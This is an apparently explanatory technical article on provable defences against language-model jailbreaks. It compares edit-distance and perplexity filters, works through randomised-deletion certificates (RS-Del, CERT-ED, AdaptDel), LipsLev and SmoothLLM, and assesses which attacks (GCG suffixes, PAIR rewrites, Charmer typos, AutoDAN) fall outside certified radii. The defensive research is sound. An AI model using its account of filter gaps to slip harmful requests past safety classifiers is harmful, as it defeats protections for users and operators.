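| | Low perplexity | High perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| **Few edits** | "Show me how to bake sourdough bread at home" (4 edits) | "Tell me hqw to bzke sourdxugh brvad at home" (4 edits) |
| **Many edits** | The loaf rewrite (at least 31 edits) | The original followed by 40 random symbols (40 edits) |

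A limit of ten edits accepts the prompts in the table's top row, and a perplexity filter accepts those in the left column. LatentBreak's prompts with the fewest word swaps belong in the top left, PAIR's rewrites mostly in the bottom left, and GCG's strings in the bottom right. You therefore can't tell from a count of four edits whether a perplexity filter would stop a jailbreak.

A deployed filter needs only the prompt and a reference model to compute perplexity. Edit distance and word-modification rate compare the prompt with the original request, which the filter never receives, so it can't compute them.

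A filter can compare the prompt with a version it produces itself. It can normalise the text and count how many characters changed or, if it receives tokens, compare them with the standard tokenization of the same text. Either check would expose some changes that readers can't see. But a fluent rewrite in ordinary characters would score zero on both, however much it differs from the attacker's original request.

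## Defences whose guarantees are stated in edits

A filter can offer a guarantee stated in edits even though it can't measure a prompt's distance from the original request. Suppose a filter flags a harmful request and would provably also flag every text within k edits of it. Then no adversarial prompt within that distance gets past the filter, whichever attack produced it. Researchers call the proof a certificate, and the largest number of edits it covers is the certified radius.

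### What a certificate covers

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) defines a certificate as a guarantee that a classifier f satisfies f(x) = f(x′) for every text x′ in a neighbourhood of x. The paper uses the set of texts within r edits of x as the neighbourhood. When r is greater than one or two, this set is too large to test every text, so the proof has to be based on how f computes its output.

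A safety classifier suits this definition because it has only two possible outputs, so "the same decision" has an exact meaning. A chat model writes long answers that vary from one run to the next, and its answer should change when a word in the prompt changes. A request for rye bread should get a different recipe from a request for sourdough. A guarantee for a chat model therefore has to concern some yes-or-no property of the answer, such as whether the model refused. A judge has to decide whether the answer has that property, and any mistakes it makes carry over to the guarantee.

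Edit distance is the same in both directions, so a certificate can be used in two ways. A developer can compute how many edits to each known harmful request the filter would withstand. The filter can also compute a radius for an incoming prompt it classifies as harmless. If the radius is three, no request that the filter would have flagged can be turned into that prompt with three or fewer edits.

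A certificate doesn't make a filter's decision correct. If the filter wrongly passes a harmful request, it may also pass every variant of that request, and the certificate would still be valid.

### Randomised deletion, step by step

*RS-Del* works with any existing classifier. It deletes each token of the text independently with probability p, passes what is left to the classifier, and repeats this many times. The score μ is the share of shortened copies that the classifier labels harmful, and the method flags the text if μ reaches a threshold, normally 0.5.

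Now suppose an attacker substitutes k tokens. Imagine deleting the same positions from the original and the altered text. With probability p^k, all k edited tokens vanish, the two remainders are identical, and the classifier must give them the same label. In the other cases, the worst possible outcome is that every "harmful" label becomes "harmless". The score can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^k:

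score of the altered text ≥ μ − (1 − p^k).

The same bound holds for insertions. If the attacker adds k tokens, random deletion removes all of them with probability p^k, leaving a randomly shortened copy of the original. The new score is therefore at least p^k × μ, which is never below the bound above. If the attacker removes k tokens, the same argument applies with the two texts swapped, because random deletion removes those tokens from the original with probability p^k. Huang and colleagues prove that random deletion alone gives the bound for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions, by comparing each text with the longest common subsequence of the two.

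The decision holds as long as the lower bound stays at or above the threshold ν, which gives the certified radius

r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.9, μ = 0.95 and ν = 0.5, the formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.9, or 5.67, so the certificate covers five edits. Direct substitution agrees. After five edits the score is at least 0.95 − (1 − 0.590) = 0.540, and after six the bound drops to 0.481.

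Greater confidence barely increases the certified radius. With the threshold at 0.5, a perfect score of 1 certifies only six edits at p = 0.9, and certifying many more requires deleting more of the text. In Huang and colleagues' results for malware detection, where the tokens are the bytes of a program, the radius closely follows p. The last column gives the radius that the formula allows for a perfect score.

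| Deletion probability | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The detector was 98.9% accurate with no bytes deleted. It can still recognise most malware when 99.5% of a program's bytes are deleted, because programs are long and much of their content is informative. A radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file in the test.

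The guarantee is much weaker for a short request. With p = 0.9, 39% of copies (0.9^9) lose all nine words of the baking request. If the classifier treats an empty text as harmless, no nine-word request can score above 0.61, and a score of 0.61 certifies one edit. Lowering p leaves more words in each copy but lets each edit change the score more. At a threshold of 0.5, no value of p certifies more than two edits for a nine-word request.

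A lower threshold increases the radius for harmful texts. In the earlier example with a score of 0.95, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the radius from 5 to 18. The filter would then flag any text that looks harmful in a tenth of its shortened copies, which could cause many more false alarms. This problem didn't appear in malware detection, where Huang and colleagues used a deletion rate of 99.5% to raise the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy.

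Computing the exact score for a text of n tokens would require running the classifier on all 2^n combinations of deletions. In practice, the method samples thousands of copies and uses a statistical lower bound for μ. The resulting certificate holds with a stated probability, such as 95%.

### Certified radii for news, reviews and spam

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, applied randomised deletion to ordinary text, with words as the unit, and extended the proof to more than two classes. The radius is the base-p logarithm of (2 + μ₂ − μ₁)/2, rounded down, where μ₁ is a lower bound on the highest class score and μ₂ is an upper bound on the second highest. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on shortened texts so that it learned to classify fragments.

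| Task | Average words | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median certified radius (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam emails (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

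The deletion rate was 80% for AG-News, 95% for SatNews and 90% for the other datasets. The film reviews and the spam emails have the same deletion rate and nearly the same average length, but the radius for the emails is three times as large. Huang and colleagues suggest that the sentiment of a review may depend on a single adjective or a "not", which random deletion usually removes, while signs of fake news are spread through the whole text. A filter for harmful requests may be more like the review classifier, since one or two words often determine what a request is for.

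The defence also helped against attacks beyond the distance it certifies. When TextFooler attacked the film-review classifier, accuracy was 8.0% without the defence and 54.0% with it. The 54.0% figure comes from one attack with limited time, so a better attack could lower it.

A fixed deletion rate suits texts of one length. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the number of words |x|:

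deletion rate = max(p_min, 1 − c/|x|),

where p_min is the lowest rate allowed and c is roughly the number of words to keep. For the spam emails c was 23, so a 1,000-word email loses 97.7% of its words and a 228-word one about 90%. The proof becomes harder, because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate. The researchers solve this with a worst-case calculation over every possible combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions. A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group.

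The table gives accuracy, then the mean certified radius in words. The mean includes misclassified texts, with a radius of zero.

| Task | No defence | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings (Yelp) | 69.25% | 58.57%, 0.75 | 56.98%, 0.99 | 56.22%, 0.77 |
| Film reviews | 93.48% | 88.26%, 2.35 | 87.99%, 2.86 | 88.06%, 2.77 |
| Spam emails | 98.02% | 97.81%, 5.03 | 97.73%, 6.25 | 96.93%, 12.35 |
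| Unreliable news | 99.16% | 98.20%, 4.94 | 97.88%, 5.65 | 95.09%, 10.69 |

AdaptDel+ doubled the radius on spam and unreliable news but increased it little on reviews. Plain AdaptDel gives no improvement on texts shorter than average, because they keep the minimum rate. Certifying one text with any of these three methods took about 2 to 5 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, because each certificate needs 5,000 runs of the classifier. That is slow for a filter that must check every message to a chat service, though a developer could certify a fixed list of requests in advance.

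### Bounding the effect of each edit

LipsLev, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, uses no random sampling. It starts from the classifier's margin, the score of the predicted class minus the next-highest class score. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, then k edits can change it by at most k × G, so the decision holds for ⌊margin/G⌋ edits. With a margin of 2.7 and G = 1, it holds for two edits. G is called the Lipschitz constant, measured here against Levenshtein distance in characters.

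Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on G. Layers after the first receive sequences of vectors instead of characters, so the bound uses a distance that extends Levenshtein's to such sequences. Substituting one vector for another adds the distance between them to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length.

The resulting certificate holds with certainty and takes a single run of the classifier. On AG-News, LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds to check a text, compared with 29 seconds for trying every text within one edit. The exhaustive check showed that 62.07% of the texts kept their correct label under every possible single edit. LipsLev proved this for 38.80% of the texts, so it missed more than a third of those that the exhaustive check found robust. For two edits, it certified 13.93%.

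Accuracy also drops sharply. On short film reviews, a normally trained network was right 87.2% of the time, but its bound on G was about 129 and LipsLev certified none of its answers. Limiting G to 1 during training cut accuracy to 66.6% and allowed LipsLev to certify 7.2% of reviews. Always giving the more common answer would have been right for 55.7%. The best results came from a set of 50 news articles, where LipsLev certified 75.33% at two edits for a network with 98% accuracy.

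These networks had a single convolutional layer and read text character by character. Modern language models are transformers, which in general have no finite Lipschitz constant, and their tokenizers can turn one character edit into several token edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name both as obstacles to extending the method.

### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee for chat models themselves. The defence makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are jailbreaks, and the defence returns an answer that agrees with the majority. This relies on the suffixes GCG finds being fragile. Randomly changing 10% of their characters often reduced their success rate by more than a factor of ten.

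If each copy independently fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the chance that the defence succeeds is

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies and α = 0.8, the chances of exactly three, four and five failures are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the majority holds with probability 0.942. Voting helps only if α is above one half. With α = 0.4, five copies would defend successfully only 32% of the time, which is worse than one copy.

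The number of edits affects the guarantee through α. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when k or more of the suffix's characters are changed (a Hamming distance of at least k). The average prompt for Llama 2 in their tests had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix, so nearly every copy of an attack with k = 5 would fail.

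Here k is the number of random changes the defender needs to make to break an attack. Unlike in randomised deletion, it doesn't limit what the attacker may do. The guarantee covers a fragile suffix of any length, but the defender can't prove that an attack it hasn't seen is fragile.

Taken literally, the definition is also too strong. It requires every suffix at distance k or more to fail, so it is false whenever two very different suffixes jailbreak the same request. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested how suffixes behave under random changes and found that success declines gradually without reaching zero. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

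ASR(k) ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

About 4% of attacks still succeed after six characters are changed, and the success rate never falls below 1.3%. A weaker assumption replaces the old one, namely that after at least k changes an attack succeeds with probability at most ε. In the worked example, an organisation that wants 95% protection and accepts ε = 0.05 arrives at k = 6 and ten copies per prompt.

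Even the weaker version needs care, because the voting formula requires a value of α for each prompt, while the curve is an average over many prompts. Suppose 80% of attacks always fail after random changes and 20% never do. The average α is 0.8, but voting can't stop the second group, so the defence succeeds 80% of the time instead of the 94.2% the formula gives. Attacks of this kind could explain the 1.3% floor in the fitted curve. The judge could also explain it, since Robey and colleagues found that some judges count a response pointing out garbled text as a jailbreak.

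With more than six copies, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Against PAIR, which has no suffix, it only halved the attack's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defence also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), a later paper on this kind of defence, adds a step that rectifies the disrupted prompts and analyses such defences as a family. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to certify a chat model's decision to refuse. They hide a random selection of the user's tokens, repeat this many times and take a majority vote between refusing and complying.

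The paper's theorem requires the gap between the two vote shares to exceed 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the chance that every edited token is hidden, but its proof gives 2 − 2ρ. In the recommended setting the model sees 70% of the tokens, so ρ is 0.3 for a single edit and the gap would have to exceed 1.4. Two shares can't differ by more than 1, so this setting can't certify even one edit, and the proof doesn't support the radii of about 14 tokens that the paper reports for it. If the model saw only 10% of the tokens, the corrected condition would allow at most six edits, the same limit as randomised deletion at p = 0.9.

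### Which jailbreaks fall within a certified radius

The certificates come closest to covering the attacks that make the fewest edits. Charmer needed 3.44 character edits on average to jailbreak Vicuna. A character edit amounts to at most two word edits, when it adds or removes a space, so the average is at most about seven word edits. A radius of eight would usually be enough, but CERT-ED reached eight only on articles averaging 385 words. For a nine-word request, where the limit is two, the certificate would hold only if the typos fell in one or two words. Charmer's 28.02 edits on Llama 2 would rarely fall within CERT-ED's radius, and LipsLev's radius of one or two characters is too small for Charmer's edits on either model. Some of LatentBreak's prompts replace a single word, which a radius of one word covers.

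GCG appends 20 tokens. If these form 20 separate words, certifying against them requires a deletion rate p of at least 96.6%, because p^20 must be at least 0.5. At that rate, all nine words of the baking request are deleted from 73% of copies, and the filter would no longer flag even an unaltered request of that length. The radius needed also depends on whether edits are counted in words or characters. A string of 1,000 characters without a space is one word, so a certificate for one word edit covers it, while a certificate in characters would need a radius of 1,000.

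AutoDAN's passages of more than 3,000 characters contain hundreds of words, far beyond any radius reported for text. Translations into another language and PAIR's rewrites replace nearly the whole request, so they also exceed those radii. SmoothLLM's guarantee doesn't cover any of these attacks or Charmer's typos, because none of them depends on a fragile suffix. If a filter removes invisible characters first, the certificate applies to the filtered text.

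None of the certified classifiers described here was trained to detect jailbreaks, so these comparisons assume that a filter for harmful requests would reach similar certified radii. Defences that correct typos before classifying a text are simpler, but in the Charmer paper's tests they resisted attacks only under narrow assumptions about which edits an attacker may make.

Larger radii would bring a different problem, because a strong enough guarantee in edits can make a filter unusable for short requests. Huang and colleagues point out that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" are one word apart, so a sentiment classifier with a certified radius of one must get at least one of them wrong. Similarly, suppose baking bread were forbidden and a filter flagged "Tell me how to bake sourdough bread at home" with a certified radius of five words. It would also have to flag every other nine-word request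 that begins "Tell me how to", including those about fixing a bicycle.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, regard the lack of a meaningful neighbourhood in token space as an open problem and don't use edits. They recorded a classifier's internal activations for 10,000 toxic texts, drew a box around those points and checked the point in the box with the lowest toxicity score. If the classifier flags that point, it flags everything in the box. They tried this with one large box and with several smaller ones, on classifiers built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In every configuration, the boxes contained points that the classifier would let through. They can't turn such a point back into text, so it is unclear whether any real prompt would produce it.
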